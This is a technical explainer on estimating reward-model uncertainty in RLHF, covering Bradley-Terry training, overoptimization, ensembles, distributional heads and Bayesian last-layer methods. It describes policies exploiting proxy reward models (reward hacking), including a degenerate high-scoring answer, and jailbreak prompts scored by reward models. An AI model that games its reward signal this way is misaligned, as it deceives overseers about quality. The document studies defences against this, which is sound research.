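# Lightweight uncertainty estimates for reward models as a penalty against exploitation

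## Reward models, overoptimization and the uncertainty penalty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who cannot read every response that a model produces in training. The best-known method that uses a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model learns from a finite set of human judgments, so it makes errors, and a language model optimized strongly enough for a high score ends up exploiting them. One remedy is to estimate how uncertain the reward model's score is for each response and subtract some of that uncertainty from the score. The most direct way to estimate it is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers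 have looked for methods that need less.

### Learning scores from comparisons

The training data are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. To get from such choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring y depend only on the difference between the two scores:

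P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, the proxy reward. The function σ turns any number into a probability: equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other. If the network puts the preferred response two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts that response two points behind, the loss is 2.13.

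A reward model is usually a language model with a set of learned weights added after its last layer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) describe this design in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. The last layer represents the prompt x and response y as a vector, the embedding e(x,y), and the weights φ project this vector to a single score, r̂(x,y) = φᵀe(x,y).

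The loss depends only on differences between scores, so, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*, adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt fits the data equally well. This makes it hard to compare reward models, because the lowest of five scores means little if each model has its own zero point. They fix this by adding a small loss on (r̂(x,y⁺) + r̂(x,y⁻))², which pulls the scores for each pair towards an average of zero.

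The loss also gives the reward model no error bar on its scores. A probability of 88% predicts which of two responses an annotator would choose. It does not indicate how many similar comparisons the model was trained on, and the model can output the same probability for text unlike anything in its training data.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

In reinforcement learning, the score trains the language model, which the literature calls the policy π. The policy starts as a copy of a reference policy π_ref, and training maximizes

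E[r̂(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is a penalty on drift. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and the KL coefficient β sets its weight. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. The objective also has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*:

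π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x,y)/β).

Each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times an exponential function of its proxy reward r̂, so errors in r̂ are exponentiated too. At β = 1, overrating a response by five points makes it about 148 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimization, and the customary measure of how hard is

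log n − (n−1)/n,

in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The formula comes from ranking the possible responses by score. If u₁ is the rank of a random response, as a fraction between 0 and 1, the best of n has density n·u₁^(n−1) where a single draw has density 1. The average logarithm of that ratio is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 12,500, about the most that researchers have tried in tests of uncertainty penalties, it comes to 8.4 nats.

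Beirami and colleagues proved that this number is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers present it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. This condition is likely to hold for long free-form answers but fails for one-word answers.

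### When the score rises and quality falls

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) gives an extreme example of overoptimization. After long reinforcement learning, a policy was prompted for an example of a company that gives back to the community, but its answer named no company. The answer began with stiff sentences about transparency and compliance, then repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy reward model scored it 7.1, while a larger reward model, treated as the ground truth, scored it −0.9.

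The two numbers are on different scales, so the eight-point gap between them is not meaningful by itself. The trends during training are better evidence. The proxy reward rose throughout, while the larger model's score began to collapse after a few thousand steps. This is overoptimization, where further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward r*. A response like the one above, with a proxy reward far above its true reward, is called an exploit.

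The larger model is called a gold reward model, and most measurements of overoptimization depend on one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because human labels at every stage of optimization would have cost too much. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

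The gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. It fit d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The first formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though it is good for comparing runs of the same method.

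Larger proxies and more data both help, but the gains from data are slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that a proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. (Plain log M fitted the smallest proxies about as well, and it also flattens quickly.)

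The design's weakness is that the gold model is also learned, so text that both models overrate counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors, and that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. Gold labels are also less noisy than human ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%, and flips a quarter of its gold labels to simulate the disagreement.

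There is some direct evidence that an evaluator related to the reward model can understate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences and evaluated the resulting policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization. A gold model differs from their larger reward model because it supplies the training labels, but the risk of shared blind spots is similar. A falling gold reward is therefore good evidence of overoptimization, but a steady one is weaker evidence that there is none.

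### Subtracting the uncertainty

Why does the true reward fall, when it could simply stop rising? Plain noise in the scores is not enough to explain it. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Whoever picks the highest score then picks partly for lucky noise, and gets less than the score promised. But Gao and colleagues show that for each extra point of proxy reward the expected true reward still goes up, by

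Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(noise)).

This fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind slows the gains but never reverses them. They attribute the reversal mainly to responses that fall outside the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers were better in every comparison used to train the reward model, so it may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

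The uncertainty penalty builds on that diagnosis. It replaces the proxy reward with

r̂(x,y) − k·u(x,y),

where u is an uncertainty estimate, meant to be large where the proxy reward may be far from the true reward, and k sets how much the uncertainty counts. Statisticians call such a quantity a lower confidence bound. Take, as an invented example, a strange response with r̂ = 7 and u = 3, and an ordinary one with r̂ = 4 and u = 0.5. Without a penalty the strange response wins. With k = 2 the scores become 1 and 3, and the ordinary one wins.

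The underlying assumption is that exploits lie where the reward model has little data. Yang and colleagues expect that near the training data a high score probably belongs to a good response, but that far from the data it may well not. The loop of "quality and quality" fits this assumption, since annotators are unlikely to have compared much text like it. The assumption fails if the labels are misleading. If annotators consistently prefer answers that only look right, the reward model has plenty of data and u can be small, but the score is still wrong. For this reason the relevant quantity is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

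The KL penalty already discourages strange responses, but it penalizes any departure from the reference policy, including departures that the reward model can score reliably. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping in their reinforcement learning runs. It limited how far the policy moved without raising the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A good u would penalize only the departures whose scores are doubtful, so it has to differ between responses to the same prompt. If u is the same for all of them, subtracting it changes neither the best-of-n ranking nor the exact solution for π*.

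### What a full ensemble costs

An ordinary reward model does not supply u. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, the most common source is an ensemble of several reward models, whose disagreement serves as the estimate. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with the same data and settings but different random seeds, so the models differed in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They tried using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance across the five. The last is the penalty above, with the variance as u.

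Training compute grows with the number of ensemble members. Coste and colleagues say that fine-tuning a few extra copies takes relatively little compute, which is true compared with pretraining a larger model. But each copy may need long training. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three separate reward models for three passes through the data each, because the ensemble failed to prevent overoptimization when each model had only one pass. A single model with three scoring layers reached a similar gold reward after one pass. The most diverse ensembles need far more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes so that the members would not all inherit the same starting point.

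Memory is the harder limit, because the reward models have to be available alongside the policy and the reference policy during reinforcement learning. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 70 gigabytes for five 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 14 for one. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical for large models. They add that a developer who has to fit several reward models into memory must choose smaller ones, which tend to be worse.

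Every member of the ensemble also has to score every response. The best-of-n test by Coste and colleagues used 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, so an ensemble of five would have to produce 62.5 million scores. Generating the responses and scoring them with proxy and gold models took about 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble has to score each new batch as well. Using small trainable adapters on one shared network reduces memory use, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each adapter still has to score each sample. Their alternative computes u from the embedding that a single reward model has already produced.

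*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that any variance penalty helps only insofar as the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty. A lightweight estimate u may fail to do this in two ways. It may not rise on exploits at all, because reward models with the same training data can make the same mistake and agree on it. It may also stop rising on exploits once it is part of the objective, because the policy then gains as much from responses that make u wrongly small as from responses that make r̂ wrongly large.

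## Missing data and human disagreement as two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's score for a response can be uncertain because the training data contained few similar responses, or because people disagree about the response, which asking more people won't resolve. Developers penalize uncertainty on the assumption that exploits occur where data are scarce. But some of the uncertainty estimates that take the least compute, which a reward model outputs alongside its score, mostly measure disagreement.

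### Splitting the variance

Scarce data cause epistemic uncertainty. Human disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data itself (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*).

To make this exact, let R be the rating that a randomly chosen annotator would give to a response. Let θ be one complete hypothesis about how people rate responses (in practice, one setting of the reward model's weights). Under θ, ratings of the response have mean μ_θ and variance s_θ². The training data leave many values of θ plausible, and the total variance of R is

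Var(R) = E_θ[s_θ²] + Var_θ[μ_θ].

The mean of the variances, E_θ[s_θ²], is the aleatoric part, the spread of ratings that would remain if we knew θ. The variance of the means, Var_θ[μ_θ], is the epistemic part, which measures how much the average rating differs between plausible hypotheses.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible, and ratings of a response average 2 under one and 6 under the other. Individual ratings have a variance of 1 under both, so the aleatoric part is 1. The two averages each lie two points from their mean of 4, so their variance, the epistemic part, is 4, and the total is 5. Enough further ratings would rule out one hypothesis and bring the epistemic part to zero, but the aleatoric part would stay at 1.

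The same split applies to comparisons. Let p be the share of annotators who would prefer response y to y′, and count a label as 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 otherwise. For a given p the label has variance p(1−p), so

Var(label) = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p).

When the predicted preference is 50%, the total uncertainty is 0.25, however it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If thousands of labels are evenly divided, p is almost certainly close to 0.5 and nearly all of the 0.25 is aleatoric. If everyone would agree but the training data don't indicate which response they would prefer, p is either 0 or 1 and all of the 0.25 is epistemic. An ordinary reward model gives the two responses equal scores in both cases, so its output can't be used to tell the cases apart.

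### Three test cases

Suppose 4,000 annotators rate a response that argues for a higher inheritance tax, and half give it 1 out of 5 while half give it 5. The ratings have a standard deviation of 2, so aleatoric uncertainty is as high as a five-point scale allows. But the average rating of 3 has a standard error of only 2/√4,000, or about 0.03. If the true reward is the average opinion, the proxy reward can be almost exactly right.

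Suppose an answer gives 17 × 24 as 418, in a format that no annotator has labelled. The correct product is 408, and anyone who checked would mark the answer down, so aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero. Epistemic uncertainty is high because the training data doesn't determine how the reward model scores this format. If the format happens to score well, optimization will find it, so an uncertainty penalty has to catch cases like this.

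A third case comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset that combines two sets of comparisons. Raters were told to prefer helpful responses in one set and harmless responses in the other. These instructions conflict when a user asks what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, since listing the tools is more helpful and refusing is more harmless.

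The reward model does not receive the rater's instructions as input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. More comparisons of the same kind would not remove the disagreement, so it counts as aleatoric. But if the developer recorded the instructions and gave them to the reward model, most of the disagreement would become predictable. So whether disagreement counts as aleatoric depends on the model's inputs. Similarly, a record of each annotator's politics might explain much of the split over the inheritance tax.

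### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can output a spread as well as a score, at the cost of a few more weights after its last layer. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train such a model on ratings rather than comparisons. Their dataset, HelpSteer2, scores each response separately on attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded score R under a normal distribution. This is the same as minimizing

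log s + (R − μ)²/(2s²).

A weighted sum of the attribute scores gives the reward, and the sum of the attribute variances gives the uncertainty.

Most preference data contain only comparisons, so Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a mean and a standard deviation to those. They treat the value of each response as a draw from its own normal distribution, and maximize the probability that the preferred response has the higher draw:

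P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²)).

Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below c. The formula is Thurstone's 1927 model of comparisons, which *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents alongside Bradley-Terry. If the means are two points apart and both standard deviations are 1, the response with the higher mean wins 92% of the time. Raising that response's standard deviation to 3 lowers its win rate to 74%. Siththaranjan and colleagues also fit a categorical version, which gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. Its likelihood is the probability that the value sampled for the preferred response is higher than the value sampled for the other, with ties counted as half.

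The probabilistic uncertain reward model, or PURM, which Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, also gives each response a normal distribution, but keeps the logistic function σ from Bradley-Terry:

P(y preferred to y′) = E[σ(t)], where t is normal with mean μ − μ′ and variance s² + s′².

The average has no simple formula, so training estimates it from random samples of t. If both standard deviations are zero, PURM reduces to Bradley-Terry. (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general probabilistic model in a similar way.)

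A normal distribution describes the inheritance-tax ratings badly, since it puts most of its probability near 3, a rating that nobody gave. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, avoids this by predicting quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. For each attribute, 19 linear layers on a frozen language model predict the 5%, 10% and so on up to the 95% quantile. The loss for a predicted quantile q at level τ is

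τ·(R − q) if R ≥ q, and (1 − τ)·(q − R) if R < q.

Raising q slightly reduces the loss at a rate of τ for every rating above q and increases it at a rate of 1 − τ for every rating below q. The two effects cancel when a share τ of the ratings lies below q. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at q and tails of unequal length. For the inheritance-tax response, the quantiles below 50% would be 1 and those above 50% would be 5.

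A second network then weights the attributes according to the prompt and adds their weighted quantiles at each level. That sum is the true quantile of the combined reward only if the attributes rise and fall together. If the annotators who find a response unhelpful are the ones who find it safe, the sum overstates the spread.

### What the spread measures

Under the loss that Lou and colleagues minimize, the best s² for a group of responses that the network treats alike is the average of (R − μ)², the squared distance of the recorded ratings from their mean. With more data, this average settles at the actual variance of the ratings rather than falling to zero as an epistemic estimate would. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that they are not modelling uncertainty from limited data, and Dorka describes quantile regression as a model of aleatoric uncertainty. Lou and colleagues also treat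 the variance as aleatoric. For epistemic uncertainty, they train three such models and measure how far the models' rewards differ, which brings back the extra computation of an ensemble.

In PURM, the learned variance depends on the shape of the sigmoid σ, which is concave above zero and convex below it. When the means rank the preferred response higher, a wider distribution lowers the likelihood, so training shrinks the standard deviations. When the means rank it lower, a wider distribution raises the likelihood, so the standard deviations grow. Responses whose labels often contradict the means therefore end up with larger standard deviations. But if the network memorizes every training label, the means no longer contradict any of them, and the standard deviations keep shrinking however noisy the labels were.

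Training on comparisons also limits what a variance output can learn. If two responses have equal means, both comparison formulas give 50% whatever the standard deviations, so an evenly split pair carries no information about s. Evidence that a response is divisive has to come from comparing it with clearly better or worse responses, where the divisive response loses or wins less reliably than its mean predicts.

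There is good evidence that these models can detect disagreement. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues made the value of some options depend on a hidden coin flip, and their models gave those options high variance. On HH-RLHF, their mean-and-variance model attributed 11% of the variation in value to hidden context when trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 23% when trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, and 47% when trained on both. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that single-score reward models give similar rewards whether or not annotators agree, but that distributional models can identify divisive responses. The models that did this best on HelpSteer2 were trained on annotators' full five-point judgments. Many datasets keep only a majority label or a single score, and Dorka leaves training on the raw conflicting labels to future work. With one label per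 response, the spread reflects variation among responses that the model represents similarly, including real differences in quality that its features miss.

The spread far from the training data is a separate problem. The loss is a sum over training examples, so it has no term for a response unlike any of them. Suppose log s is a linear function of the embedding, and the embeddings stay fixed. Gradient descent then changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training embeddings. If part of a new embedding is at right angles to all of those, its effect on s depends only on the initial weights, which can raise or lower s. When training also changes the layers below, s is harder to predict on unfamiliar text, but the loss still includes no target for it there.

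Lou and colleagues nevertheless report much larger variances on unfamiliar inputs. For these they used multiplication problems, reasoning that language models are weak at arithmetic. Their appendix lists three problems with correct answers, including 233 × 6,124, and three familiar examples from HelpSteer2. The familiar examples had consistent scores, so a model that had learned only label noise should also give them low variance. Variance can therefore rise on unfamiliar text, but the test does not separate unfamiliarity from label noise.

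A different loss can remove almost all of the spread. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a score at random from the predicted distribution and minimizing its squared distance from R. On average that loss is (μ − R)² + s², which is smallest when s is zero, and in practice s fell to about 0.01. This version ranked responses better than the likelihood version built on the same base model, scoring 92.9 against 91.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better. A developer who chose between them on accuracy alone would therefore get a model with almost no uncertainty estimate.

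### PURM's test of its uncertainty

Sun and colleagues claim more for PURM: that its uncertainty responds both to inconsistent labels and to unfamiliar data. They do not use s itself as the estimate. They argue that a wide distribution can still be clearly separate from all the others, and measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses. For two responses the overlap is

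√(2ss′/(s² + s′²)) · exp(−(μ − μ′)²/(4(s² + s′²))),

which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distant ones. The uncertainty estimate u is the average overlap with many other responses.

One experiment tested for aleatoric uncertainty by training PURM on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. PURM's average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. A second experiment tested for epistemic uncertainty by comparing ordinary chat from RewardBench with five unfamiliar datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was lower on the chat data than on the others. Neither an ensemble of five reward models nor a single model with several scoring heads showed either pattern clearly.

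These results are weaker evidence about the learned standard deviations than they appear, because overlap also depends on the means. If a share f of the labels is reversed, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model best fits a pair with an obvious winner with a score gap of log((1 − f)/f), which is 2.2 points at f = 0.1, zero at 0.5 and −2.2 at 0.9. With a constant standard deviation of 1 for every response, the overlap between the two score distributions rises from 0.55 to 1 and then falls back to 0.55. A model that has learned nothing about its own uncertainty would therefore produce the same rise and fall.

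The test on unfamiliar data has a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues averaged the overlap between responses within each dataset, and this overlap depends on the distance between scores as well as the standard deviations. With standard deviations of 1, two responses four points apart overlap by 0.14, and two responses one point apart overlap by 0.88. If PURM gave all the legal answers similar scores, its uncertainty would rise even if its standard deviations stayed the same. The ensemble and the multi-head model did not have this advantage, because their uncertainty was the spread of their scores. Computing the overlap with a constant standard deviation would show how much the learned standard deviations add.

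A response that scores far above all the others overlaps with few of them, so its u is small even if the high score comes from an exploit. With standard deviations of 1, a response eight points above the rest has an overlap with them of about 0.0003, and the penalty almost disappears. During policy training, Sun and colleagues compare each response with up to a million recent ones, so an exploit's uncertainty would rise as the policy repeated it. The penalty would be weakest when the policy first found the exploit.

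### Whether to penalize disagreement

Hahami and colleagues group PURM and quantile models with ensembles and Bayesian heads, which put a probability distribution over the last layer's weights, as sources of a reward distribution for a pessimistic objective. The penalty is calculated the same way whichever kind of uncertainty produces the spread. Lou and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both report better policies when they use their uncertainty estimates as a penalty in training. But the reasons for and against penalizing human disagreement are separate from those that apply to missing data.

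Dorka argues for giving low rewards extra weight. An average reward doesn't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that some users love and others hate, and even occasional bad answers can put users off. Dorka replaces the average reward with the average of −exp(−λr), which gives low values more weight. With λ = 1, the inheritance-tax response, rated 1 by half the annotators and 5 by the other half, scores the same as a response that everyone rates 1.7. A policy trained on this objective had better low quantiles than one trained on the average reward, with a similar average. However, these quantiles and averages were measured with the same reward model used to train both policies.

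Siththaranjan and colleagues have more direct evidence from jailbreaks, prompts written to draw a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. They measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF did so for 25% of the prompts. Their categorical model did so for 32% when they ranked answers by the mean, but 13% when they ranked them by the 1% quantile. With either ranking, its accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The lower quantile helps because one group of raters finds a harmful answer helpful and the other finds it unacceptable.

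The same penalty can suppress a good answer that matters to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of them from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few depend on it. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, the average is 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention it. But the standard deviation is 4.4, and subtracting it gives −3.2, which is below the zero for leaving the grant out. This happens because the standard deviation counts strong approval against an answer as much as strong dislike. A low quantile is less severe here, at −1, but it still favours leaving the grant out.

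On a political question, any answer that takes a position will divide people. If all the candidate answers divide them equally, the penalty cancels out. But a vague answer or a refusal may divide them less, and the penalty then pushes the policy towards evasion. Collecting more labels would not help, because it does not reduce the disagreement.

Penalizing disagreement may also fail to catch exploits. Almost all annotators would reject the answer from the previous section that repeated "ensure quality and quality", just as they would reject 17 × 24 = 418. A model that predicted disagreement perfectly would give both answers a spread near zero, so they would receive almost no penalty. The jailbreaks were easier to catch because the training data contained the conflict they exploited.

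Lou and colleagues reply that high uncertainty of either kind means the reward model cannot make a confident prediction. That is true of one annotator's rating but not of the average, which the 4,000 inheritance-tax ratings determine to within a few hundredths of a point. If the true reward is the average, disagreement among annotators does not make the proxy reward wrong. Penalizing disagreement is a reasonable way for a developer to avoid answers that some people hate, but that is a different goal from correcting the reward model's mistakes.

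Disagreement does make the average harder to learn. With n ratings of standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is s/√n, so 25 ratings as divided as those on the inheritance tax would leave a standard error of 0.4 points. A variance output estimates s but not n. To flag answers unlike anything in the training data, an estimate also has to depend on how much relevant data the reward model had.

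## Uncertainty from the reward model's last layer

A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding of the response. Standard statistical methods can be used to calculate how precisely a dataset determines the weights, and therefore how precisely it determines a new response's score. The calculation uses only embeddings that the reward model already produces. However, it assumes the embeddings are correct, and the training data usually consists of comparisons, which are easy to count incorrectly.

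### The Bayesian linear head

Let z be the embedding of a prompt and response and θ the weights, so that r̂ = θᵀz. The Bayesian linear head, as *RewardUQ* describes it, treats θ as uncertain and z as known. Before any data, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. A comparison between a preferred response with embedding z⁺ and another with embedding z⁻ multiplies the probability of θ by σ(θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻)), the Bradley-Terry probability of the label. The negative logarithm of the whole product is, up to a constant,

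L(θ) = Σ −log σ(θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Training the last layer with the usual reward-model loss plus a penalty on large weights finds the most probable weights, θ̂.

The exact distribution around θ̂ has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The slope of L is zero at θ̂, so for nearby weights

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂),

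where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂. The probability of θ is proportional to exp(−L), which makes it approximately normal with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The second derivative of −log σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so

H = Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI, with w = p(1 − p),

where p is the model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response. A score θᵀz is a linear function of θ, so it is normal too, with standard deviation

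u(x,y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Each comparison adds to H along the direction in which its two embeddings differ. In a direction with many such differences, u shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number. In a direction where no pair differed, H contains only λ, and u stays as large as it was before training. So this estimate depends on the amount of relevant data, unlike the variance outputs of the previous section.

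The weight w is 0.25 when the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.10 when the preferred response leads by two points, and 0.007 when it leads by five. It falls because a comparison with an obvious winner provides little information about the exact size of the gap. *RewardUQ* sets every w to 1, because the true weights change whenever θ does, and recomputing the sum after each new batch of labels would take too long. Since w is never above 0.25, this gives every comparison at least four times its true weight. The extra weight cuts u to half or less in well-covered directions but leaves it unchanged in uncovered ones, so no single penalty coefficient k can correct for it.

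The λ in H should also match the penalty used in training. Training code usually minimizes the average loss over n comparisons, but H uses the sum, so a training penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² corresponds to nλ in H. *RewardUQ*'s formulas use the same λ in both places. Its main training set has 62,000 comparisons, so u in uncovered directions is √62,000, or about 250, times as large as it would be with nλ.

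Once H⁻¹ is in memory, calculating u takes little extra computation. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has embeddings of length d = 4,096, so H⁻¹ is a d×d matrix with 16.8 million entries. At four bytes each, the entries take 67 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model's weights. Computing zᵀH⁻¹z takes on the order of d² operations, about 17 million multiplications per response, while running the model takes roughly 7 billion per token. Building H takes one pass over the preference data to collect the embeddings, and inverting it takes one matrix inversion.

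The method also works on a reward model someone else trained. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it after training, without changing the architecture or training procedure. The paper's reward model has only about 512 weights in its last layer, and the paper uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect from people.

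### A width that counts single responses

Zhang and colleagues use a formula of the same shape with a different matrix. Writing e for the embedding, their uncertainty estimate is

u(x,y) = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ (e⁺e⁺ᵀ + e⁻e⁻ᵀ).

M and H take the same amount of computation, but M includes each response in the preference data separately, while H includes only the difference between the two responses in each pair.

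Their theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, the true reward differs from the proxy reward by at most b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) plus a constant. A smaller δ requires a larger b. The best δ for a given dataset is hard to know in advance, so they tune b by hand. The resulting interval therefore has no known probability of containing the true reward.

The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another, and a positive definite matrix means the network can fit any labels on its training inputs. In the infinite-width limit, training hardly changes the embeddings, so the true reward is a linear function of them plus a bounded error. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumptions by citing earlier work that successfully applied a similar kernel analysis to language models.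 Real reward models have finite width, and their embeddings can change considerably when training updates all the layers.

A more basic problem is that the proof relies on a result for data in which each item has its own outcome, such as whether a reader clicked on an article. It uses this result to show that the estimated weights φ̂ are close to the true weights φ*, in the sense that (φ̂ − φ*)ᵀM(φ̂ − φ*) ≤ b², and then converts this into a bound on the score. In a comparison, however, the two responses' chances of winning add up to one, and the loss depends only on the difference between their embeddings. If φ̂ and φ* differ only in a direction where no pair differs, they predict the same labels, and no number of comparisons can show which is right, even though M can be large in that direction.

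### One response, two answers

A small example shows how far apart the two matrices can be. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and the data are 100 pairs in which the chosen response is (1,1) and the rejected one is (0,1). Set λ = 1, every w to 1, and b = 1. Each difference is (1,0), so

H = [101, 0; 0, 1].

For the other matrix, adding up 100 copies of each response gives

M = [101, 100; 100, 201].

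A new response with embedding (0,3) has an uncertainty of √(9/1) = 3 with H and √(9 × 101/10,301), or about 0.30, with M.

M gives the small number because the second coordinate equalled 1 in all 200 training responses. But it never differed within a pair, so the labels contain no information about its weight. The new response has a true reward of 3 if the true weight is 1, and −3 if it is −1. Both weights fit all 100 labels equally well, so the proxy reward is off by at least 3 for at least one of them. b would have to be about 10 to cover both. With 10,000 pairs of the same kind, it would have to be about 100, because M keeps growing while the labels still contain no information about this weight.

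An identity makes the difference between the matrices exact:

(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + (z⁺ + z⁻)(z⁺ + z⁻)ᵀ = 2(z⁺z⁺ᵀ + z⁻z⁻ᵀ).

Using M therefore assumes that each comparison reveals the sum of the two rewards as precisely as their difference, but an annotator's choice cannot give such precise information about the sum.

Whether a value of 3 is a useful warning depends on what the second coordinate represents. Suppose it measures length, and annotators only compared answers of equal length. Their labels then give no information about the weight on length, so the large u from H is warranted when a policy triples the length of its answers. But if the coordinate represents the subject of the prompt, every response to the new prompt has a 3 there. The unknown weight then adds the same amount to all their rewards and doesn't affect which response is best.

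M may still be a useful measure of how familiar a response is. Zhang and colleagues found that their width rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward during policy training. This is evidence that the number can work as a warning, but it does not justify calling the number a confidence width.

### Uncertain scores, certain comparisons

The subject example is a case of the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues point out, that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A Bayesian head therefore has two different uncertainties. One is for a score and the other for a comparison between responses y and y′ with embeddings z and z′:

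√(zᵀH⁻¹z) and √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)).

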